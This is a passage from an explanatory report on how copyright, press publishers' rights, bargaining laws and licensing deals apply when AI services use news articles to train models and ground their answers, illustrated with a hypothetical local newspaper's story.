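**Purpose and character of the use.** The company would argue that it answers questions, often from several sources at once, while the Courier publishes articles. The Courier would reply that both served the same purpose, telling a parent about the fire doors. The Courier seems to have the better argument on this factor, though a court may give the company some credit for convenience. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled against a service that let clients search television news and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court considered the clip function somewhat transformative because it helped clients find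 what they wanted, but that was not enough to make it fair use.

**Nature of the work.** Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction, and more from published works than from unpublished ones. Both points favour the company, though this factor rarely decides a case.

**Amount used.** The service copied the whole article for grounding. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), however, the Second Circuit gave more weight to how much the public could see. Google had scanned entire books, but it showed searchers only short snippets and designed the service so that nobody could piece together a substitute for the book. An answer that gives only the bare facts would do well by that standard, while a long paraphrase that follows the article from beginning to end would do much worse.

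**Effect on the market.** This is usually the most important factor along with purpose, and each side has a strong case.

The Courier would first argue that it had lost readers, relying on Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment and on Pew's finding that people rarely click the sources a summary cites. Similar evidence mattered in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), where a federal judge in New York rejected the fair use defence of a service that sent clients excerpts from news stories, partly because the clients rarely clicked through to the full stories.

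The company would reply that readers leave because they have learned the facts, which copyright lets it supply. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year in a snippet and never buys the biography. The author loses a sale, but copyright doesn't protect the date, so the loss doesn't count against fair use.

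If a court accepts this, most of the traffic evidence measures the wrong thing. Suppose 60 of every 100 people would open the Courier's story if they saw no AI answer, 35 would open it after a bare-facts answer, and 30 after the close paraphrase. The Courier loses 30 visits to the paraphrase, but it would lose 25 of those to a bare-facts answer too, so only five result from copying its expression. Agarwal and Sen removed the whole summary from the page, so their experiment can't separate the five from the 25. A publisher would need a test that compares differently worded answers to the same question.

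The Courier's better argument is that a company that copies its article for grounding without paying deprives it of a licence fee, however the company words the answer. Some AI companies already pay publishers for this use. Lost licensing revenue counted heavily against TVEyes. The usual objection is that this argument is circular, because a publisher can only charge for a use if the law requires permission for it. The Second Circuit addresses this by counting only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Each new deal strengthens the case that grounding is such a market, though a deal with a national newspaper doesn't prove that anybody would have paid a weekly.

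Market dilution would be harder for the Courier to prove. It would have to show that AI-written text is crowding out human journalism, and Stein hasn't said whether he accepts the theory. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* thought publishers must prove either that AI dilutes their market or that chatbots use their prose.

### The suits against Perplexity

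Perplexity is a clearer test of grounding than OpenAI because its main product searches the web and writes an answer to every question. The Times's complaint describes Perplexity's slogan, "skip the links", as an open invitation not to visit the sites whose work it uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026).

| Publisher | Latest reported stage |
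|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the New York Post | Judge refused to dismiss or transfer the case in August 2025; deadline for expert evidence was 19 October 2026 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | Perplexity moved to dismiss part of the suit in November 2025 |
| The New York Times and Chicago Tribune | Perplexity moved to dismiss most claims in April 2026; the papers opposed this in May |
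| CNN | Perplexity moved to narrow the suit in August 2026 |

There are no reports that any of these courts has ruled on whether Perplexity's answers infringe. In the Dow Jones case, Judge Katherine Polk Failla decided only that the publishers could sue in New York, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. That case is the furthest along, so it may produce the first decision on whether a grounded answer is fair use. Discovery runs until October 19, 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026).

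Perplexity's first defence is that its users make the copies, and it is saving fair use for later. US law holds a company directly liable only for its own "volitional conduct", roughly an act that causes the copying. In the *Cablevision* case (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though the cable company owned the machine and chose which channels were available. Perplexity says its users likewise press the button and everything afterwards is automatic. It adds that Judge Stein was not asked to rule on this argument in the OpenAI litigation.

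The comparison with a cable customer, who knows which programme she is recording, works best when someone pastes in a link to a Times article and asks for a detailed summary. It works poorly for the parent in Eastholme, who asked about fire doors, because Perplexity's system chose both the Courier's article and the wording of the answer. According to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), the Times and the Tribune similarly argue that Perplexity can't blame users for the output of a system it built.

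If the users make the copies, publishers can still try to hold Perplexity liable for helping them. That became harder in 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a music industry case against an internet provider. Perplexity reads the decision to mean that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or tailored its service to infringement. In *Cohere*, McMahon had used a looser test, whether the company knew or had reason to know of the infringement, so that part of her ruling may not last. If courts accept Perplexity's reading and also agree that users make the copies, a publisher whose article is copied in an answer could be able to sue only the person who asked the question.

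But Perplexity has not asked the court to dismiss the claim that it copied articles to build its index and ground its answers. It cannot attribute the crawling to users, because the crawling happens before they ask anything. The Times and the Tribune will therefore still have a case even if the court dismisses their claims over the answers.

Another company may do some of the copying. The Times and the Tribune allege that Perplexity uses indexes compiled by others as well as its own crawlers. In November 2026, Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reported that the Times and a group of regional papers had accused Brave, which runs a search engine, of selling scraped news to the biggest AI developers.

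### Hot news

American law once gave news organisations some protection for facts themselves. During the First World War, the British and French governments barred William Randolph Hearst's International News Service (INS) from sending war reports over their cables. INS instead took Associated Press (AP) stories from the early editions and bulletin boards of AP members on the East Coast and wired them to its own papers. Because of the time difference, some western INS papers could print AP's news as early as AP members there.

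In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court accepted that AP had no copyright in the facts. It nevertheless held that fresh news was "quasi property" between competitors, although the public could repeat it as they liked, and that INS was trying to profit from work AP had done. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that facts become free for everyone to use once published and that any exception should come from Congress.

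The ruling lost its force as national law in 1938, when the Supreme Court held in *Erie v. Tompkins* that federal courts could no longer make general common law. New York and a few other states kept the hot-news doctrine. The Copyright Act of 1976 then displaced state laws that give rights equivalent to copyright, so a hot-news claim now survives only if it involves more than copying.

In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the Second Circuit set out when a "hot news" misappropriation claim survives preemption by federal copyright law. The publisher must have gathered the information at some cost, and the information must be time-sensitive. The defendant must be free-riding on the publisher's effort and competing directly with it. Such free-riding must also reduce the incentive to gather the information so much that it threatens the existence or quality of the service. The NBA lost because Motorola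 used its own people to collect the scores it sent to pagers.

The same court narrowed the doctrine again in *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011). A financial news site had published banks' stock recommendations before the market opened. The court found no free-riding, because the site was reporting news the banks had created, had gathered the recommendations itself, and had credited each one to the bank that made it.

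The Courier's claim would be better than the banks' in one respect, because it discovered facts about somebody else, as AP's correspondents did. An AI service that answers from its article on Saturday has done no reporting of its own and competes for the same readers. But an answer that says "according to the Courier" gives credit, which INS did not, and the service could argue that it is only reporting what the Courier found. The final requirement would be the hardest to meet, because the Courier would have to prove that AI answers threaten reporting like its own, with evidence that separates their effect from everything else that has hurt local newspapers.

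In April 2025, Judge Stein dismissed newspapers' claims of unfair competition by misappropriation against OpenAI and Microsoft, holding that federal copyright law displaced them.

Even a successful claim would protect a story for only hours or days, since the information has to be fresh. That might help with an exclusive, which draws most of its readers in that time. But a broader right would cause problems for publishers, because they also use facts from each other's stories. The regional site that rewrote the Courier's story on Friday used its facts in much the same way as the AI service did, and on other days the Courier follows up stories that the regional site found first.

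## Publishers' rights and bargaining laws outside the United States

In the United States, a newspaper relies on the same copyright law as a novelist. The European Union gave press publishers a right of their own in 2019, and Australia and Canada later passed laws to make platforms negotiate with publishers. Most of these laws were passed before chatbots could answer questions about the news, so courts and governments are now working out how far the laws apply to AI answers.

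### What the EU right covers

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets a press publisher established in an EU country decide whether online services may copy its publications or make them available to the public. The publisher holds this right separately from the authors' copyright, so it can sue without proving that it acquired the copyright in every freelancer's article. It owes the authors an appropriate share of what it earns from the right.

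The right lasts for two years from the 1 January after publication, whereas copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. If the fire-door story came out in October 2026, protection would expire at the end of 2028. Two years is enough to cover most grounding, since people usually ask chatbots about recent news.

The Courier has no such right, because it is British and the UK never adopted the directive. If Eastholme were in Ireland, an AI service could still link to the story without permission, because the right doesn't cover links. That exception wouldn't extend to the paragraph of text beside the link.

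Individual words and "very short extracts" can also be used without permission, but the directive doesn't specify how short the extracts must be. Quoting "a mop holds open the door" would almost certainly be allowed. The near-verbatim answer about the green stickers has 37 words, and it is hard to say whether that is short enough. In 2015 a German arbitration board proposed a limit of seven words under an older national law. According to the directive's preamble, the exception should not be read so broadly that the right loses its effect.

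The right doesn't cover bare facts either, so an answer that gives only the sum, the number of schools and the missing inspections would be as lawful in Ireland as in New York.

### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns a request for a chatbot summary of an article published by Like Company, which runs several free Hungarian websites funded by advertising. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) reports that one of these websites published the 579-word article on 21 July 2023, about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Someone then asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article in Hungarian, naming the website.

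The chatbot described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and said critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. According to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, none of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.) Rijo says an unknown user asked the question, while Bonadio says the publisher asked it to test the system. If Bonadio is right, the site didn't lose a reader to this answer.

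Like Company sued Google under the press publishers' right and confirmed that it wasn't claiming copyright. It alleges that Google trained its models on the articles and repeatedly reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. On 3 April 2025 the Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. Two of its four questions asked whether training involves copying that needs the publisher's permission and, if so, whether the EU exception for text and data mining allows it. The other two asked whether a chatbot's answer can reproduce a press publication or make it available to the public.

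Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whom the judges don't have to follow, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges then began deliberating and will rule later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court not to answer the training questions because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar also didn't consider training an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it. He added that the text-and-data-mining exception generally allows training unless the publisher has reserved its rights. He called some of his views on these hypothetical matters provisional.

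He does regard grounding as an online use. In his view, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's reproduction right by accessing the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It can also infringe if its answer goes beyond the facts and reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. To prove that the chatbot also makes the article available to the public, the publisher would generally have to show that its answers systematically reuse that expression. That would mean querying the chatbot many times and keeping the results.

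Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent them. Under that test, Perplexity would struggle to argue, as it has in New York, that its users make the copies. But a company with good safeguards could avoid liability for occasional lapses, and Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures.

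Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbots. Szpunar rejected this, because a publisher may leave Google's bots unblocked just to keep its place in search results.

### How the test would work for a newspaper

Under Szpunar's test, the close paraphrase of the Courier's opening would infringe only if the parent could recognise the article's expression in it and no longer needed to read the story. A publisher could easily prove only one of these conditions. The bare-facts answer may tell the parent everything she wants to know, but it copies none of the article's expression. The close paraphrase keeps the stickers and the mop in the reporter's order. However, it covers only the first 48 words of an 1,800-word article, so she may still want to read the rest.

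In Szpunar's view, Like Company's own example doesn't seem to pass the test. The invented pool probably weakens its claim, since an answer that is half invented takes less from the article, even though such inventions do the most harm to publishers' reputations. Publishers would need a different law to complain about that harm.

The paywall route doesn't help Like Company much either, because its articles are free. Rijo understands the opinion to also cover chatbots that bypass a block on bots, so a free site might gain some protection from chatbots other than Google's by adding a network block.

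Szpunar thinks his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this. A party is in a strong bargaining position when it can walk away without losing much and the other side can't. Schrepel points out that a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Szpunar had recognised the risk to publishers eight points earlier.

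Publishers lose less by refusing than Schrepel suggests, because Google's settings now let them keep their articles out of its AI answers without leaving Search. But he is right about substitutes, since the regional site's version is usually an adequate replacement if the Courier withholds its story.

### How France made Google negotiate

Germany had already shown that a right to refuse may be worth little on its own. It created a similar national right in 2013, and the following year the publisher Axel Springer stopped Google from showing extracts from some of its titles. Springer said traffic to those titles fell by about 40 percent from Google Search and almost 80 percent from Google News. It gave in after two weeks and let Google use the extracts for free.

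France adopted the EU right in July 2019, and Google tried the same approach there, announcing that it would show extracts only from publishers that allowed this for free. Most agreed. But in April 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith and not to change how it displayed publishers' articles during the talks. It fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for disobeying the order, and in June 2022 it made a set of commitments from Google legally binding.

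In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of its commitments, in its fourth decision in the case in four years, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*. CAIDP's *French Competition Authority Fines Google €250M for Breaching Commitments* explains that the commitments were meant to ensure fair negotiations and a transparent way of working out payment, and that Google broke four of the seven and did not cooperate properly with the trustee who monitored it.

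Part of the decision concerned Bard, now called Gemini. Google had trained it on articles from publishers and news agencies without telling them, according to Reuters' *French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine* (2024). Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers also could not refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in other Google services.

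France's competition authority did not decide whether Bard had infringed the press publishers' right. MediaLaws' *Google vs publishers* notes that the authority looked only at whether Google had kept its commitments. It also did not formally find that Google had abused its dominant position. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French neighbouring rights saga* (2024) points out that the two fines, €750 million in all, punished Google for disobeying an order and breaking its commitments. The money went to the French state, but publishers gained a stronger position in the negotiations.

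In July 2026 the authority took the same approach with Meta, ordering it to resume good-faith negotiations with French publishers and news agencies, supply data and not change how it displays their content, according to Clubic's *Droits voisins* (2026). After nearly 300 French titles brought the August complaint over AI Overviews, Google said it had changed how it calculates payments to the press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026).

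On 19 November 2026 the French parliament gave final approval to a law that assigns much of this work to ARCOM, the media regulator. Boero (2026) reported in *Droits voisins* that ARCOM will be able to demand data from platforms, penalise them and set the payment. If it can set payment only for uses that the press publishers' right covers, its power over AI answers will depend heavily on the judgment in *Like Company*.

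### What EU countries may require

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar Italian system in May 2026. Italy requires online services to negotiate with publishers and provide the data needed to calculate a payment, and its communications regulator, AGCOM, sets the amount if they can't agree. Meta argued that this was incompatible with EU law. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) broadly upheld the system, subject to checks by the Italian court. The court reasoned that only the services know what they earn from the use of news, which puts publishers in a weaker position in negotiations.

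The judgment also limits such systems. The payment must be for permission to use the publications, the publisher must be free to refuse permission or grant it for free, and a service that doesn't use the publications can't be made to pay.

In another opinion on 19 November, Szpunar applied the same approach to a Belgian law. He accepted supervised negotiations and a duty to share necessary data, which publishers would have to keep confidential. But he said both sides must remain free not to sign a contract, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

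A European regulator can therefore stop a platform from hiding a newspaper's articles to pressure the newspaper during negotiations. But it can't make a platform pay if the platform stops using news altogether, as a large platform has done in Canada.

### Australia's threat and Canada's duty

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 gave news businesses bargaining power through the threat that the government could designate a platform. A designated platform would have to negotiate with eligible news businesses. If they couldn't agree on payment, each side would make a final offer and an arbitrator would choose one. This discourages extreme offers, because the arbitrator would probably choose the other side's.

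Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, then restored it after the government amended its bargaining bill. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers that Rod Sims, who led the Australian competition regulator at the time, later put at more than A$200 million a year. The government never designated any company under the law. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it wouldn't renew its deals. The government could still have designated Meta, but Meta could have removed news again.

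Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires large search engines and social media services to bargain with news businesses, with arbitration as a last resort. A company can get an exemption if it makes sufficient deals on its own. Only Google and Meta were big enough for the law to apply.

Meta avoided the duty to bargain with publishers by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on the two services. Publishers received no payment from Meta and lost readers they used to reach for free.

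Google kept linking to news in Canada and agreed to pay news organisations C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, through a fund. In return, the Canadian regulator exempted it in October 2024 from bargaining with publishers under the Online News Act for five years. The payment doesn't depend on how Google uses the articles, so Google owes no more when an AI Overview replaces a list of links. The Act covers large search engines and social media services, and the government hasn't explicitly extended it to chatbots.

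### Australia closes the exit

Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on 20 August 2026. The law is designed so that platforms can't avoid it by removing news. It applies to Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn whether or not they carry news, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. They must pay 2.5 percent of their local advertising revenue unless they make deals with Australian publishers. Stan reports that they need deals with eight news businesses.

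Money spent on deals with publishers reduces the charge, as AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) explains. Deals save a company money only if each dollar spent on them takes more than a dollar off the charge. For example, a company with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$50 million without any deals. If A$1 in deals took A$1 off the charge, the company would pay A$50 million either way. If A$1 in deals took off A$1.50 (a rate invented for this example), A$33.3 million in deals would clear the charge and save the company A$16.7 million.

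A companion law distributes whatever the government collects to news organisations. It gives extra weight to journalists at regional and smaller publishers, and AdNews reports that the final version raised this extra weight from 10 to 20 percent. That would help a paper like the Courier, which is not well known and so is unlikely to be chosen by a platform that wants eight partners.

The charge under Australia's News Bargaining Incentive doesn't apply to AI companies, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). OpenAI can therefore sell advertising beside answers about Australian news without owing it. The law covers Google as a company, and replacing links with AI answers won't reduce what Google owes as long as its advertising revenue doesn't fall.

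### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed giving AI developers an automatic licence to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, which would take away publishers' right to refuse. Once developers made money from their models, they would pay a share of their revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A single organisation would collect the royalties and pass them on to copyright owners. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, dissented and wanted an exception for text and data mining instead.

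India's licensing plan would give publishers no bargaining power because it leaves them nothing to negotiate. It would spare small publishers the cost of negotiating and AI companies the cost of finding millions of rights holders. But the licence covers only training, not grounding. Unless Indian lawmakers extend it, publishers could receive royalties for training, the less damaging use, and still have to sue over grounding. The news agency ANI has been suing OpenAI in Delhi since November 2024.

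| Scheme | Can a company avoid payment by dropping news? | AI answers | Payments to publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Italy | Yes | Depends on the *Like Company* judgment | Negotiated deals; regulators may set the price |
| Australia, 2021 code | Yes | Not mentioned | Over A$200 million a year at first |
| Australia, 2026 charge | No | AI companies exempt | None when it passed in August 2026 |
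| Canada | Yes, as Meta did | No extra payment from Google | C$100 million a year from Google |
| India, 2025 proposal | Only by not training on protected works | Training only | None unless it becomes law |

### The suits in Japan and Canada

Publishers in Japan have gone to court over AI answers without waiting for a bargaining law. The Yomiuri Shimbun, the country's largest newspaper, sued Perplexity in Tokyo on 7 August 2025. It alleges that Perplexity copied 119,467 of its articles between February and June that year, and claims about ¥2.17 billion, or roughly ¥18,000 an article. Later in August, Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun also sued Perplexity, seeking ¥2.2 billion each. They say Perplexity ignored their robots.txt instructions and gave false information while citing them as sources.

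Japan is often called the easiest place to train AI because its copyright law allows copying for data analysis unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner's interests. The newspapers' suits against Perplexity, however, are largely about its answers. Another provision lets search services show small parts of a work with their results, and the newspapers will argue that Perplexity shows far more. If they win, Japan could be fairly strict about AI services basing answers on retrieved articles, even though it is very permissive about training.

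The Canadian case puts more emphasis on training. In November 2024, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press, CBC/Radio-Canada and the owner of the Toronto Star sued OpenAI in Ontario, accusing it of infringing their copyright, getting around technical barriers and breaking their websites' terms of use. They asked for up to C$20,000 per article. OpenAI argued that the case didn't belong in Ontario, partly because it had trained its models elsewhere. The court rejected that argument in November 2025 and let the case continue there, without deciding whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

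Canada has no general fair use defence, so OpenAI would have to show that its copying was fair and served a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research or news reporting. Canadian courts interpret "research" generously, so the purpose requirement may be easier to meet than it looks.

### Copyright policy in the UK

The Courier is in fact British, so it has neither the EU right nor a bargaining law, but its government has stopped backing a change that would have weakened its copyright. In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Only 3 percent of those who answered its online questionnaire supported this, while 88 percent wanted companies to get a licence in every case. The respondents weren't representative of the public, but the government took their opposition seriously and said in March 2026 that it no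 longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence.

The existing law therefore still applies, and its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies the Courier's archive in Britain to train a commercial model needs permission or another defence. For answers about current events, it might claim fair dealing for news reporting, which requires it to name the source and take no more than is fair.

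Few of the largest models are trained in Britain, though, which limits how much the law can help the Courier. Getty Images, a photo agency, had to drop its training claim against the AI company Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model didn't store the pictures. Getty received permission to appeal. Answers shown to readers in Eastholme are easier to connect to the UK, so copyright may protect the Courier better against a close paraphrase than against training.

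### Refusing, bargaining and being paid

An exclusive right most helps publishers whose work is hard to replace and who can afford to enforce it. The Courier might persuade a chatbot company to pay to use its investigation during the few days when nobody else has the story. After that, the company loses little by refusing. The Courier must also discover the copying and prove it in court.

A duty to bargain addresses some of these problems by requiring the platform to share data and giving a regulator or arbitrator the final decision on price. It works well when the platform wants to keep using news, as Google does. But a paper like the Courier, with four reporters, still needs someone to negotiate for it and would have to join a group to get much attention.

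Publishers can receive statutory payments without a lawsuit or a negotiator. If a fund paid £10,000 a year per journalist, the Courier would get £40,000 a year for its four journalists. It would get the same amount if its reporters had spent those four months rewriting press releases, and it would depend on politicians to keep the formula. In August 2026 the Australian government lowered the cap on one news company's share of a platform's charge from 25 to 17 percent, then restored it about a week later after Nine and News Corp objected.

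A charge like Australia's has one advantage over the other two approaches when AI writes the answers, because it stays the same however Google words them. Under the EU right, a chatbot company can avoid needing permission or paying by reducing the Courier's story to its facts, which models are good at.

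## Licensing deals and how the price is set

In May 2024 OpenAI signed a contract with News Corp, which News Corp's own Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. No bargaining law required OpenAI to pay. It could have repeated the facts in the Journal's stories for free, so it must have been paying for something else. Private contracts like this one account for the largest known payments for AI use of news, but few publishers have one, and no AI company is likely to offer one to a paper like the Courier.

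### What publishers sell

A contract may cover a publisher's archive for training, its new articles for grounding answers, the right to display extracts, and the use of its name. News Corp sold OpenAI old and new material for training and for answering users' questions, according to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's site. Le Monde's 2025 contract with Perplexity covers answers but not training.

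An archive loses much of its value to the buyer once the buyer has trained a model on it, which may weaken the publisher's position when the contract comes up for renewal. Demand for new articles lasts longer. Some publishers also sell faster delivery. The Associated Press (AP), for example, sends Google a feed of real-time information for the Gemini app, so Google doesn't have to wait for a crawler to find each story.

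Display rights matter because copyright protects wording. The Washington Post lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotes and links, so OpenAI doesn't have to worry about how closely an answer follows a Post article. Few publishers seem to sell the use of their names separately, but many contracts provide for crediting the publisher. The AI company also gains from that credit if people trust an answer more when it cites an outlet they trust, as the Ipsos survey suggested.

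AI companies are reluctant to pay for content they think they can use without a licence. Google's head of public policy for copyright told UK lawmakers that the company doesn't need a licence to train on pages without a paywall, Digiday reported. Google does pay for what it calls "specialised, non-public content", and argued in a policy paper covered by Press Gazette that such deals are the most likely to last.

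Part of the price may not be money. The Japan Times (2024) pointed out that the News Corp figure includes credits for OpenAI's technology. Credits are worth their face value only to a publisher that would have bought the technology anyway. Digiday reported that Axios received both funding to open four local newsrooms and access to OpenAI's technology to build its own products.

### Four ways to pay

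Suppose a chatbot company fetches the Courier's fire-door story 40 times and uses it in 5,000 answers. Each answer earns the company one cent in advertising, and the Courier supplies a third of the material. The usage rate in the table is invented.

| Payment | Calculation | What the story earns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | The same however often the company uses the story | Nothing extra |
| Per use, at 0.2 cents | 5,000 × $0.002 | $10.00 |
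| Half the revenue, shared by contribution | 5,000 × $0.01 × ½ × ⅓ | $8.33 |
| Per crawl, at 0.1 cents | 40 × $0.001 | $0.04 |

A fixed fee gives the publisher a predictable income, but the fee doesn't rise if the chatbot becomes ten times as popular. Payment per crawl has a similar flaw, since the AI company can fetch a page once and use the copy in thousands of answers. Payment per use and revenue shares follow the audience more closely, but the publisher has to trust the company's figures.

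Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and many British regional papers, chose payment by usage in its 2026 contract with Amazon. Its chief executive, Piers North, told staff that this gave the company more control and visibility than a flat fee. More than 30 news publishers have joined the SPUR coalition, which in June 2026 proposed a standard format for AI companies to report what they use. Josh Muncke of The Economist, which joined SPUR soon afterwards, expected that getting AI companies to release the data would be the main difficulty.

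### Deals with known terms

The table draws mainly on a running list kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Most of the sums come from press reports, because the companies rarely disclose them.

| Date | Publisher and AI company | What the company gets | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | News Corp, OpenAI | Archive and new articles, for training and answers | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
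| December 2024 | Future, OpenAI | Content for ChatGPT's users | "Not financially material" to Future |
| May 2025 | The New York Times, Amazon | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20–25 million a year |
| November 2025 | People Inc, Microsoft | Articles for Copilot | Per use, rate undisclosed |
| December 2025 | CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and others, Meta | Current content for Meta's assistant | Undisclosed |
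| December 2025 | The Guardian, The Washington Post and others, Google | Display rights and delivery for AI features | Cash, amount undisclosed |
| March 2026 | Reach, Amazon | Material for the Nova model and Alexa's answers | By usage, rate undisclosed |
| March 2026 | News Corp, Meta | Archive and new articles | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |

Even the largest fees are a small part of these companies' revenue. Amazon's payment is just under 1 percent of The New York Times's 2024 revenue. News Corp could receive about $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together, a little over 1 percent of its roughly $8.5 billion annual revenue. But a licence costs little to supply once the articles exist, so much of the fee may be profit.

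AI companies kept signing licensing deals with publishers in late 2026. On 30 November, Davies (2026) reported a multi-year contract between Condé Nast and Meta in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Earlier that month, Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, AP, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. Apple offered more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, partnerships for its Siri assistant on undisclosed terms (Editor and Publisher, *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*).

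### Marketplaces and paid crawling

Negotiating a contract requires lawyers and executives on both sides, which makes little sense for a newspaper whose articles might earn a few hundred dollars. Marketplaces and standard licences are meant to make such small sales worthwhile.

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace pays publishers when an AI product uses their articles. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer, and the company wants other AI companies to buy through the marketplace. People Inc was the first publisher to join, followed by USA Today Co. and later AP, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. If other AI companies join, a publisher can reach several buyers through one arrangement.

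Cloudflare, whose network can block AI crawlers, can also charge them. Under its Pay Per Crawl system, the publisher sets a price for each request. A crawler that requests a page gets a "payment required" message with the price, and its owner can pay or go without the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the publisher. Cloudflare also has a system called Pay Per Use. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares it with Microsoft's and Google's schemes. Neither Cloudflare system gives publishers a practical way to charge Googlebot, because blocking it would hurt them too much.

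*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide to AI payments published by Prebid, an industry group that develops advertising software. Rates in the guide start at $0.001 a page, while direct deals reach $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest publishing groups. At that lowest rate, the Courier would need 40 million paid fetches a year to cover a salary of $40,000.

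### Machine-readable and collective licences

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, lets a publisher state its terms in a form that crawlers can read. A line in robots.txt points to a separate file, which lists the permitted uses and what each costs. The Courier could allow search indexing for free, charge for every answer that uses an article and refuse training altogether. Early supporters included Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc, but no large AI company had promised to pay under RSL when it launched. A crawler can ignore an RSL price, as it can anything in robots.txt, but the price may help in court as evidence that the company could have bought a licence.

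The organisation behind RSL also set up a collective modelled on those that license music for thousands of songwriters. A collective negotiates once, collects the money and divides it among its members. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a "Spotify-like" collective scheme (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). The scheme divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less when the product uses its article only to check a fact.

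The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body with about 2,200 members, has negotiated licences that members can opt into. Under the first, from March 2025, the AI company ProRata pays publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work. That share is generous, but ProRata's search engine has a tiny audience compared with Google's. A year later the Alliance signed a similar agreement with Bria, which pays according to how often its product uses the content. Figures for what a small newspaper earns from these schemes are hard to find.

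### A model of the price

Economists often analyse a negotiation by comparing what each side would get with a deal and without one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the sides can divide the gains by paying money, and neither is a more skilled or patient bargainer, they gain equally.

For a publisher and an AI platform, this gives:

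fee = ½[(platform's gain from a deal) − (publisher's gain from a deal before the fee)]

The publisher's gain before the fee can be negative. Suppose a publisher earns 100 when the platform doesn't summarise its articles and 94 when it does. A deal that permits summaries then costs the publisher 6 before the fee. If the platform gains 10 from the summaries, the fee is ½[10 − (−6)] = 8. The publisher ends up with 102 and the platform keeps 2 of its 10, so each is 2 better off than without the deal.

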